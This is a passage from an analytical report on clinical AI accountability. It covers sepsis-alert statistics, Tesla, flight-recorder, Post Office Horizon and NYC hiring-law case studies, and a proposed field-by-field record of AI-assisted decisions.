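| Septic patients whose alert was dismissed | 20 | 45 | 10 |
| Of these, dismissals judged mistaken on review | 4 | 20 | 3 |

Doctors on the medical wards dismissed the alerts for 45 of 100 septic patients, compared with 10 of 50 on the surgical wards. A board that saw only alerts per case and override rates would think the two groups of wards were performing equally well. Some dismissals were reasonable because treatment had already started, so experts reviewed the charts and judged 20 of the 45 on the medical wards to be mistakes. That figure takes the most work to produce and is probably the most useful one in the table.

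The surgical wards may not be better, because 60 of their alerts have no recorded response. If 12 of those alerts were for patients with sepsis and doctors dismissed all 12, the surgical total would rise from 10 to 22 of 50, or 44%, almost the same as on the medical wards. The board should see the number of missing records next to any rate that those records could change.

A board also needs the dates of model changes. When Wong and colleagues set both versions of Epic's model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis, roughly half the share for the second. A hospital that upgraded could see its alerts per sepsis case fall by almost half, and a board that didn't know when the model changed might wrongly credit a training course. Raising the alert threshold can also reduce alerts per case, but the model then misses more patients. A board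 that sets a target for alerts per case should also track missed cases.

Even "alerts per case" can be counted in several ways. In the same study, staff would have to handle 4 to 8 alerts for each correct one if an alert counted as correct when sepsis occurred at any later point in the hospital stay, but 21 to 35 if sepsis had to occur within the next 12 hours.

The definition of sepsis also matters. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. Of those encounters, 5,832 involved sepsis under a definition common in research, but only 2,366 did under one based on Medicare's quality measure. A hospital should choose its definition and time window before it sees the results, or managers can pick whichever combination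 looks best.

### Patients for whom no alert appeared

The table covers only cases that triggered an alert, so it omits the septic patients the model missed, who may be the ones the hospital most needs to know about. If the model catches 60% of cases and the table includes 350 septic patients, about 233 others never triggered an alert.

A 2021 study of the first Epic model at the University of Michigan found this problem on a large scale. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by NHLBI, the federal institute that supported the research. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), but it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. The hospital could have worked out from the alerts alone that about one in eight was correct,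 but not that two-thirds of the sepsis cases had produced no alert.

The study also measured the model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Michigan's result was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.77 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, and that its analysis wasn't wrong. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across studies of the model's first version.

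In 2022, Epic released the second version, which uses a different type of model. Wong and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at all four health systems. But Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the original, and 95 used the new one.

Storing every score makes missed cases easier to investigate once someone has linked the scores to patients' outcomes, but some patients have no usable score. The model's second version isn't reliable in the first hour without a blood count, and between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at the four systems met the study's definition before the model could produce a usable score. That definition required cultures and antibiotics, so the study could not count patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

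A hospital can look for missed cases by reviewing a random sample of patients who had no alert. At the four systems, about 1% to 3% of these patients had sepsis, so reviewing 100 charts would find only about one to three cases. It is quicker to start with deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care, then check how the model had scored those patients. This method misses patients who recovered despite late treatment, so a small random sample is still worthwhile.

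Before approving a new model, a board could also require a trial in which nobody relies on its results. At Mass General Brigham, the software scored every adult patient for more than five months without showing clinicians the results. Dutta and colleagues could then look for missed cases, knowing that the alerts hadn't changed anyone's treatment.

### How many hospitals check their models

The newest national figures on hospitals' local checks of AI appear to come from a 2024 survey published by ASTP, the federal health-technology office. Of hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% monitored models after introducing them. Fewer did so for most or all of their models, with 71% evaluating accuracy, 57% checking for bias and 58% monitoring.

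Almost all the remaining hospitals answered "don't know" rather than "no". For example, 15% didn't know whether anyone had checked accuracy. The survey was meant for the person at each hospital who knew most about its health technology, so these hospitals' boards are unlikely to know either. The true figures could be worse, because only about half of hospitals responded and nobody verified the answers.

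ASTP found that 74% of hospitals had more than one group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter had four. It compares this to banking, where operating staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. Sharing responsibility can work well if each group has its own task, but a board should ask which group would switch off a failing model.

The 2024 questions on local checks covered predictive AI, but Richwine and colleagues report that hospitals' use of generative AI rose from 32% that year to 77% in 2025. Testing facilities may be lagging. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, describes an industry survey in which 93% of health systems had deployed AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it.

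### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in September 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists its seven elements: governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The governance element matters most for boards. Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* says hospitals should keep their governing body informed about how they use AI, its outcomes and its possible drawbacks.

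Unlike *Caremark*, the guidance is relevant to non-profit and government hospitals as well as companies. But it isn't binding, and a hospital could report "outcomes" to its board by counting the alerts its model raised. The numbers of mistaken dismissals and missed cases would be much more informative.

In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary AI certification, and CHAI published playbooks to help hospitals prepare. The certification covers an organisation's governance and monitoring, not individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certified hospital could still be using a poor sepsis model. Directors should treat the certificate as evidence that the hospital has a process for finding problems, and ask what problems it has found.

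### How liability insurers treat AI

A malpractice policy usually covers a claim of negligent care whether or not software was involved, unless the policy says otherwise, so it would probably cover the family's claim in the invented case. Large health systems often insure themselves for much of this risk, which gives their boards a direct financial interest in what the alert records show.

Exclusions for AI have begun to appear in other kinds of insurance. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These are more likely to matter if a chatbot on the hospital's website gives a visitor harmful advice than if a sepsis score is wrong, because the score isn't generative AI and general liability policies often exclude professional care anyway.

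The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. The wording removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI, including claims that a company's AI policies or training were inadequate. Without insurance, directors of a Delaware company might have to pay the settlement themselves in a suit brought on the company's behalf, because state law generally doesn't let the company reimburse them. A board should check its own policy for such wording at each renewal.

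Malpractice insurers don't appear to have agreed on a standard set of AI records to demand. But an insurer can ask on an application form whether a hospital tests and monitors its models, and a wrong answer can put the hospital's cover at risk. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had misdescribed its login security, and the two sides agreed to void it. A hospital that tells its insurer it monitors every model should therefore be able to produce the monitoring results.

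Records matter even more for insurance against poor AI performance. Armilla, which arranges such cover through Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that can pay when an AI system performs much worse than it did in initial testing. A customer would need comparable records from before and after the decline to support a claim.

Some AI developers are also buying malpractice insurance. Tanner reports that Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has a policy. Brian Anderson of CHAI sees this as a possible sign that technology companies will accept some liability, as the AMA wants them to.

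Insurers could eventually use hospitals' records to set prices, because a hospital can count mistaken dismissals every quarter, while malpractice claims can take years to arrive. But if an insurer charged more for a high override rate, hospitals would have a reason to press doctors to accept even false alerts. Mistaken dismissals and missed cases would be a better basis for the premium, although a hospital that looked hard for its errors could then pay more than one that didn't.

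## When records have led to accountability and when they have not

No malpractice verdict seems to have depended on a stored AI recommendation yet, so the best evidence on whether such records lead to accountability comes from outside medicine. The table compares four cases.

| | Tesla crash in Florida, 2019 | Airliner accidents | Post Office prosecutions, 1999–2015 | Hiring software in New York City, since 2023 |
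|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a record exist? | Yes, in the car and on Tesla's server | Usually, unless the recorder has overwritten it | Yes, every keystroke and a list of known bugs | Often nobody outside the company knows |
| Who held it? | The maker, and whoever had the wreck | A government investigator | Fujitsu, which built and ran the system | The employer |
| Who could demand it? | The police, and the victims through a lawsuit | The investigator | The Post Office under its contract, and defendants only through the Post Office | Anyone, for a summary of the audit |
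| What followed? | A $243 million verdict, which Tesla appealed | Published findings and often safer aircraft | Over 900 wrongful or doubtful convictions | Few published audits and little enforcement |

Famous cases are a biased sample because they rarely include claims that settled quietly on the strength of a clear log, or claims that no lawyer would take because the log was gone.

### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

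On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up a phone, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Within about three minutes the car had packed its sensor video and other data into one file, uploaded it to Tesla and deleted its own copy. This comes from Electrek (2025), a car-news site whose account is highly critical of Tesla but draws on the trial transcript. The police asked for the data several times, and Tesla told the plaintiffs it didn't have the file.

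Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the chip until something overwrites them. The plaintiffs hired an engineer to recover data from the Autopilot computer and enlisted a self-described hacker to decode it. The hacker found the file, according to The Spokesman-Review. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. It has denied hiding the data on purpose.

The data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Hit With $243 Million Verdict After Hacker Recovers Deleted Autopilot Crash Data*. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds, which is very little time for a driver who is looking for a phone but enough for a computer to sound a warning or start braking. An annotated video that the hacker made from the data showed Autopilot plotting a path straight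 through the Tahoe, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*.

Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation came to $42.5 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) notes that Tesla had successfully put the full blame on drivers in earlier crash cases.

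The crash file can't have decided the case alone. The plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Their lawyers needed design documents and experts to prove these claims about the product. Jurors also heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted data, which may have increased the punitive award, but nobody can tell by how much.

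Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). If the court based the limit on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to $127.5 million and Tesla's total to $170 million. If it used the full compensation of about $129 million, which includes McGee's share, the limit would exceed the punitive damages awarded and so would not reduce them.

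The plaintiffs won partly because a second copy of the file survived in the wreck, which Tesla didn't control. The family in the invented sepsis case might have no second copy to look for if the hospital and the model's maker both said that the 03:12 alert was gone.

### What an independent investigator adds to a flight recorder

People who call for AI logging often compare it to the "black box" on an airliner. An airliner has two black boxes. One records measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, and the other records sound from the cockpit. The handling of the boxes after a crash matters as much as their contents.

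In the US, the airline must preserve the recorders for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agency independent of the aviation regulator. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. US law accordingly bars the NTSB's report from lawsuits over the accident and restricts lawyers' access to the cockpit sound recording.

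This gives pilots, airlines and manufacturers less reason to hide what they know, though they still worry about being sued. It also lets investigators pursue causes that may not help either side in court, such as a confusing checklist or a mistake by the regulator. A malpractice trial over the sepsis alert would focus on whether the defendants were careless. An investigator could also ask why so many doctors on that ward dismissed alerts so quickly.

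The families can still sue separately from a no-blame investigation, and they can use much of the factual material the investigators publish. But they don't control what the investigators look at, and the NTSB keeps claimants and their lawyers out of its investigations.

Even this arrangement can fail when nobody acts on the data quickly enough. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, off Indonesia in October 2018, searchers recovered the data recorder within days. It showed that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The US regulator warned pilots that November but let the planes keep flying, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. Investigators can only recommend that a regulator ground an aircraft.

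Recorders also lose data. In the Alaska Airlines door-plug accident, the cockpit recorder stored only the latest two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off in time after landing, so it recorded over the accident. Congress has since ordered a move to 25-hour recorders.

Hospitals have only part of this system. Peer review and patient-safety organisations offer some of the same confidentiality, but no outside investigator automatically takes custody of the logs after a patient is harmed. England set up an independent health-care safety investigator in 2023, but such a body can examine only a small fraction of missed sepsis cases.

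### Post Office Horizon

The UK's Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches in 2000. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the subpostmaster who ran it had to make up the difference and could not dispute the figure within the system. More than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

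The Post Office's Horizon records were better than those most hospitals keep. Fujitsu had a complete record of every keystroke in each branch and separate logs of bugs, and the Post Office had a contractual right to all of it. The Post Office made little use of that right, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021). When Seema Misra's defence team asked for Horizon data in 2009, staff objected that Fujitsu's contract limited the number of requests a year and that extra requests would be expensive. Misra was convicted in 2010. As far as the court knew, the Post Office had not disclosed the bug logs to any of the 42 people whose appeals the court was hearing.

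The keystroke data were the best evidence of what had happened in a branch, but a defendant also needed to know who else could write to the record and which bugs were active at the time. Fujitsu could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and these would look like the subpostmaster's own. In 2019 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found evidence that 22 bugs had a lasting effect on branch accounts.

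Some Post Office staff treated new records as a danger. One way of fixing a bug that affected around 40 branches "could potentially highlight to branches that Horizon can lose data", according to a 2010 note. The same year, a senior manager advised that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review of Horizon in court. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising on the prosecutions, wrote that he had been told of an instruction to destroy the minutes of a call about Horizon's defects. He had also heard that staff were being advised that they wouldn't have to disclose anything that wasn't minuted, and he told the Post Office that this was wrong.

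The subpostmasters got the bug logs by suing. About 580 of them brought claims over alleged losses of roughly £18 million. They settled in 2019 for £57.75 million, most of which went on the cost of the case, but their evidence was invaluable to others. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it because, according to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024), a fair trial had been impossible and the prosecutions were an affront to public conscience. Parliament quashed most of the other convictions by statute in May 2024.

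Individual managers and engineers have faced fewer consequences. Williams said in July 2026 that the remaining five volumes of the public inquiry's report were still months away (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). The police are waiting for the report before they recommend charges (Post Office Scandal, *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*). Officials have explained themselves to the inquiry, which is one part of accountability as Bovens defines it, but any criminal consequences are still to come.

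#### The presumption that the computer was right

Until 2000, English law allowed computer evidence in criminal trials only if the side using it could show that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office was among those who wanted the rule changed, according to the Law Gazette. After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

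A defendant can rebut the presumption, but the evidence needed to do so is usually inside the system, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues. In the Horizon cases, the organisation that benefited from the presumption also controlled access to that evidence. A physician could face a similar problem if a log wrongly recorded that they had dismissed a sepsis alert.

The presumption still appears to be the law in England and Wales. In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on reforming it, and in March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to abolish it (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Under the amendment, courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or reasonably could, or if the judge was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The sponsors withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred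 to change the rules of criminal procedure.

Those changes have been slow and may be modest. At its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. It worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made that June, did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft rules would go.

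The committee's worry is reasonable, since phone records and bank statements appear in a great many trials and few people dispute them. But the Lords' amendment would have dealt with most of that by admitting unchallenged evidence automatically. It would have done less about access, and a rule on reliability won't help defendants much unless they can also get the bug logs. In the same debate, according to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer error "without having proper access to the system".

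### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software before they use it and every year after that. They must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the software.

The audit compares groups by race and sex. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. However, a rejected candidate could cite that result in a discrimination claim.

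For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some don't use such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover them, because the city's rules apply only if the software's output is decisive or counts for more than any other factor. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, which is why the researchers called the problem "null compliance".

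The city's enforcement agency had similar trouble. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the agency's enforcement "ineffective". State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), reports that the agency struggled most when employers hadn't disclosed that they used AI or posted an audit. Candidates who don't know software screened them are also unlikely to complain.

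Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Unless it starts looking for unreported software, employers will still have an incentive not to publish their audits, because an unflattering audit gives critics evidence and an employer that publishes nothing is hard to tell apart from one that has no software.

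### The sceptics' case

New York's experience is close to what the accounting scholar Michael Power described in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), his book on the rapid growth of auditing in Britain. Auditors often can't check the work itself, so they check the organisation's systems for controlling it. The organisation then puts its effort into systems that are easy to audit. This reassures outsiders, though the work may be no better. When something goes badly wrong, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

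A hospital could easily end up doing the same, reporting that it logs every alert, that its hash chain passes verification and that physicians enter a reason for every override, whether or not those reasons are true.

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency about algorithms, including that disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to respond to it, that an organisation can hide the important item among thousands of others, and that seeing how a system works is different from understanding it. They recommend looking at the people and machines around an algorithm as a whole, since nobody can hold the code itself responsible.

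The cases support much of this. The Post Office's auditors checked subpostmasters by visiting branches and comparing the cash with Horizon's figure, but they never checked that figure against anything else. The Tesla file was useless to the plaintiffs until specialists decoded it. The regulator had good data from Indonesia before the crash in Ethiopia.

Power's account fits flight recorders less well, because crash investigators examine the accident itself rather than the airline's safety paperwork. Per-decision records could be used in the same way. Experts could check the work itself by comparing a sample of dismissed alerts with what happened to the patients, instead of a manager checking a control by counting completed override forms.

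### Do records deter, compensate or prevent denial?

People who favour records reply that they deter misconduct, help injured people get redress, and make it harder for organisations to deny what happened.

The cases best support the claim about redress. Benavides's family and Angulo won against Tesla, which had usually managed to blame the driver. The subpostmasters waited far too long, but they could hardly have proved that Horizon was faulty without Fujitsu's logs. Sceptics are right that the logs were not enough, but that doesn't mean the subpostmasters would have been better off without them.

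In the Post Office and Tesla cases, the records existed from the beginning but made denial harder only after the other side had a copy. The Post Office insisted for nearly two decades that Horizon was robust, while Fujitsu's own files listed the bugs. Tesla changed its position on the crash data only after the plaintiffs had recovered it.

The evidence that records deter misconduct is weak, partly because nobody can count the misconduct they prevented. At the Post Office, the prospect of disclosure seems to have deterred some staff from writing things down, but not from prosecuting people. Hospitals face a milder temptation to avoid keeping records when their lawyers advise them that extra AI records create legal risk. A legal duty to keep the records removes some of that temptation, provided somebody enforces it.

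### Four conditions for a record to work

The cases differ mainly in who held the record, whether the people harmed could get it, what happened if it was missing, and whether anyone could act on it. Four cases can't prove that these conditions are sufficient, but they suggest how the conditions interact.

**Independent custody.** Flight recorders are in independent custody after an accident, but Horizon's data never was, because Fujitsu held it and could change it. In the Tesla case, the copy in the wreck happened to serve as a substitute for independent custody. A hospital could provide a substitute deliberately by sending a copy of each alert to an organisation that neither treats the patient nor sells the model. Encrypting the copy would protect privacy, but the copy would help the family only if the hospital couldn't refuse to unlock it.

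**Access for the injured person.** Subpostmasters had a right to disclosure, but the organisation prosecuting them decided what to disclose, and many pleaded guilty without knowing about the bugs. A right of access is therefore much stronger if the injured person can use it directly against whoever has the data, and early enough to affect the outcome. Access also has to cover the system's known faults, because a patient who gets only their own score can't tell whether the model was giving everyone wrong scores that week. Rejected job candidates in New York, by contrast, are legally entitled to a summary of the tool's results across groups but not to their own score.

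The risk of court sanctions for destroying or failing to preserve evidence gives an organisation a reason to keep its data. The EU goes further, with presumptions against makers that don't disclose evidence. In Misra's case, however, the missing records disadvantaged her instead of the Post Office. She said that Horizon had doubled a shortfall in front of her trainer, who had telephoned the helpline. The Post Office replied that it had no record of the call and that the transaction logs were no longer available because too much time had passed. Misra was left to prove a fault without data that only the Post Office could have kept.

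**Accountability requires a body with the power to decide cases and a way to find them.** A court could award damages against Tesla, and Parliament could quash convictions. New York's agency could fine employers, but it depended on complaints from people who often didn't know they had grounds to complain.

One condition can partly make up for the lack of another, though in these cases nothing made up for the lack of a body able to act. Families of air-crash victims have limited access to the recorders, but an investigator with no stake in the outcome publishes their contents. The Tesla plaintiffs had no independent custodian, but they had subpoenas, money for experts and a surviving chip.

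The invented hospital meets about half of the conditions. The family can demand the records in discovery, and a court can award damages. But the hospital and the maker hold every copy, and neither would normally face a penalty for a scheduled deletion.

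## What a sufficient record would contain, field by field

Several formats for recording AI decisions already exist, but most serve one kind of reader. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveys them, including one for clinical AI that records the event's ID and time, a hashed patient identifier, the model's version, and its output with a confidence score. Those fields would identify the 03:12 alert, but none records what the physician saw or did.

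*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) also points out that many logs contain enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether the process was appropriate, for instance whether the right data were available or the model was fit for purpose. The schema it describes therefore has separate groups of fields for the quality of the decision and for any human override.

The 15 fields proposed below draw on these formats, on MedLog and on a list in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* of what the parties may need to know after a patient is harmed. No law or standard requires the whole set. The second column adds some invented details to the sepsis case, including an antibiotic that the physician had already ordered. "Prudence" means that no law clearly requires the hospital to keep that field for this alert.

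| Field | Entry for the 03:12 alert | Who needs it most | Law or prudence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case and event identifiers | Patient 4471, alert 88213 | All readers | Prudence | A wrong match brings in another patient's data |
| Times | Score 03:12:04, opened 03:20:11, dismissed 03:20:17 | Court | Partly law: HIPAA requires activity logs | Clocks that disagree can reverse the order of events |
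| System and version | Model 2.3, alert threshold 0.60 | FDA, EU authority, court | Partly law: EU logging duties from August 2028 | The hospital may list the version it bought, not the one running |
| Intended use | Adult inpatients, advisory only | FDA, EU authority | Law for the maker's instructions, prudence for each alert | Staff may use the tool differently |
| Inputs used and missing | Blood pressure 88/52 at 03:05, lactate 3.1 at 01:30, no white-cell count | Court, FDA | Prudence; California requires inputs for hiring software | Old values look current if their times are missing |
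| Output and known error rates | 0.81; on medical wards 1 alert in 6 is correct; the model catches 60% of cases | Court, FDA, board | Prudence; California requires outputs for hiring software | An average may not fit a score this high |
| What the screen displayed | Score, blood pressure trend and lactate, but no error rates | Court | Prudence | The user may not have read it |
| Who saw it | Nurse 114, physician 27 | Court, state agency | Partly law: HIPAA requires activity logs | Colleagues may share a login |
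| Judgement before seeing it | Not requested; physician opened the lab results at 03:10 | Court, board | Prudence | People may enter something vague to protect themselves |
| Action taken | Dismissed; no new orders by 04:20 | Court, board | Prudence | Staff may act outside the alert or away from the screen |
| Reason for override | "Already being treated"; antibiotic ordered at 02:50 | Court, state agency, board | Prudence; Colorado's August draft rules require one for some non-medical reviews | It may be the quickest option, not the real reason |
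| Later correction | Lab changes lactate to 2.6 at 05:00; the record keeps both values | Court | Prudence | Readers may judge the physician by the corrected value |
| Outcome link | First antibiotic dose at 05:35, septic shock at 09:40; linked by time only | Board, FDA, EU authority, court | Partly law: makers and hospitals must report some serious harm | What followed the alert may not have resulted from it |
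| Integrity proof | Hash of the alert sent to an outside body at 03:12:04 | Court | Prudence | It covers the alert but not the later dismissal, and doesn't rule out errors |
| Retention and access rule | Keep as long as the chart; log every viewing | EU authority, state agency, court | Partly law: 6 months in the EU from August 2028 | The record may point to data that no longer exist |

State agencies have little use for the sepsis record, but they would need the same fields for a rejected job applicant or tenant.

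In this version of the case, the record would show that the physician had a reason to dismiss the alert, having already ordered an antibiotic, but that the patient didn't get the drug for nearly three hours, from 02:50 to 05:35. A log of clicks would suggest only that the physician ignored a warning. The family's lawyer would want to know whether the physician should have checked that someone had given the drug, and the board would want to know how often ordered antibiotics arrive that late.

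The action field has to cover orders that staff place outside the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a pop-up that recommended blood-pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease. Physicians signed only about a third of the drug and lab orders they placed through it. Yet those who saw the pop-up ordered the recommended care for 49.9% of patients, versus 34.6% for physicians who didn't. A record of only what physicians did in the pop-up would have missed much of its effect.

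The outcome field should state how the software linked the outcome to the recommendation. In the Bern intensive care unit, Noori and colleagues found that the chance of a lactate test within four hours was 74% after an alarm and 60% at comparison times. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves.

### What clinicians should have to enter

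Software can fill in 13 of the 15 fields. A person has to supply the other two, the judgement made before seeing the output and the reason for an override, and clinicians have little time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study in which emergency physicians spent 43% of their time entering data and 28% in direct contact with patients. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, 19 emergency physicians spent a median of 1.3 hours on the EHR after their shifts ended. The EHR automatically logged a median of 5,732 actions per physician, which suggests how much software can record without anyone typing.

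*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) measured how long 1.2 million pop-ups stayed open at Duke University's health system. For inpatients, the median was 2.5 seconds when the clinician cancelled or exited the alert, and 7.1 seconds when the alert required a typed answer or a menu choice. Alerts that required a response may also have been harder to assess, so the 4.6-second difference is only a rough estimate of how much time giving a reason adds.

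At 7.1 seconds a field, a physician would need nearly two minutes per alert to fill in all 15 fields by hand. Giving just one reason for each of Duke's 53,000 inpatient alerts a month would add about 68 hours of staff time, more than doubling the total. But the invented hospital's doctors dismissed only about 1,200 first sepsis alerts in three months, and giving a reason for each would take an hour and a half in total. A hospital can reasonably ask for a reason when a mistaken dismissal could kill someone, but it shouldn't ask for one with every pop-up about a missing weight.

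The median clinician at Duke spent only 49 seconds a month on inpatient alerts, and Elias and colleagues suspect that interruptions contribute more to alert fatigue than lost time does. Just 5% of clinicians saw 41% of the alerts.

AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded conversations, might seem to offer a way around typing. The evidence on how much time they save is mixed:

- *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* associates them with 73 fewer seconds of documentation per patient.
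- *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* cites a group of 3,442 physicians in which time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit for users, and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users.
- In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, software logs showed frequent users saving 13.6 minutes a day on notes, though most of the physicians surveyed believed they had saved hours each week.

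An automated scribe would not have helped at 03:20, because a physician alone at a screen says nothing for it to record. If it wrote a plausible reason anyway, the record would contain a guess instead of the physician's reason. Automatic capture suits facts such as times, inputs and orders, but the physician has to supply the reason.

### Short reasons or free text

Requiring a reason doesn't guarantee a useful one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh. Physicians had to choose a reason from a menu, but 43% of their choices were "physician approved override" and 38% were "no overridden reason selected". Only 0.3% of overrides included free text, and about two-thirds of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

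Yet pharmacists who reviewed 307 of the overrides considered 79% appropriate. The sample gave rare alert types extra weight, so that figure doesn't apply to all 4.2 million. Still, many of these physicians probably made sound decisions but left nothing in the log that they could use to defend those decisions.

The wording of the menu also determines what a hospital can learn. Samal and colleagues' pop-up wouldn't close until the physician accepted it, deferred it or gave a reason for overriding it. Physicians chose one of four reasons for 661 of 742 overrides, and all four were plans, such as "will review chart". A physician who simply disagreed had to choose "other". The free-text comments were sometimes much more informative, for example "white coat syndrome" (blood pressure that rises only in the clinic), although one was "x". Physicians could also avoid giving a reason by clicking "remind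 me next visit", which they did for 182 of 1,243 alerts.

Forcing a response caused a more serious problem, because the pop-up came with a drug order already ticked. In four cases a physician appears to have signed an order by mistake, and one patient later found a drug on their list that they had never taken.

I would therefore use a short menu with nothing selected in advance and an optional line of text. For the sepsis alert, the options could follow the reasons that clinicians gave in interviews about Epic's model:

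- already being treated or tested for sepsis
- assessed, and another cause is more likely
- not on this patient's team
- dealing with something more urgent.

Software can check the first option against the patient's orders. A physician who picks the second should give the other cause in a few words. Picking the third should send the alert to the right team, and picking the fourth should bring it back within minutes. Physicians may avoid the fourth because it would look bad in court, but it's the option from which a board would learn about understaffing.

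The record should also show whether people carried out the plans they gave as reasons for an override. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts, the most common reason given was "will monitor as recommended", at 44%. The software could check for the promised test a day later and add the result to the record.

A physician who orders blood cultures from the alert shouldn't have to give a reason, since the order explains the response. No one should have to explain the same decision twice, either. A clinician told Khan and Schnipper that medication alerts kept appearing even after the team had sent its reasoning to the pharmacy.

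### What goes in the chart

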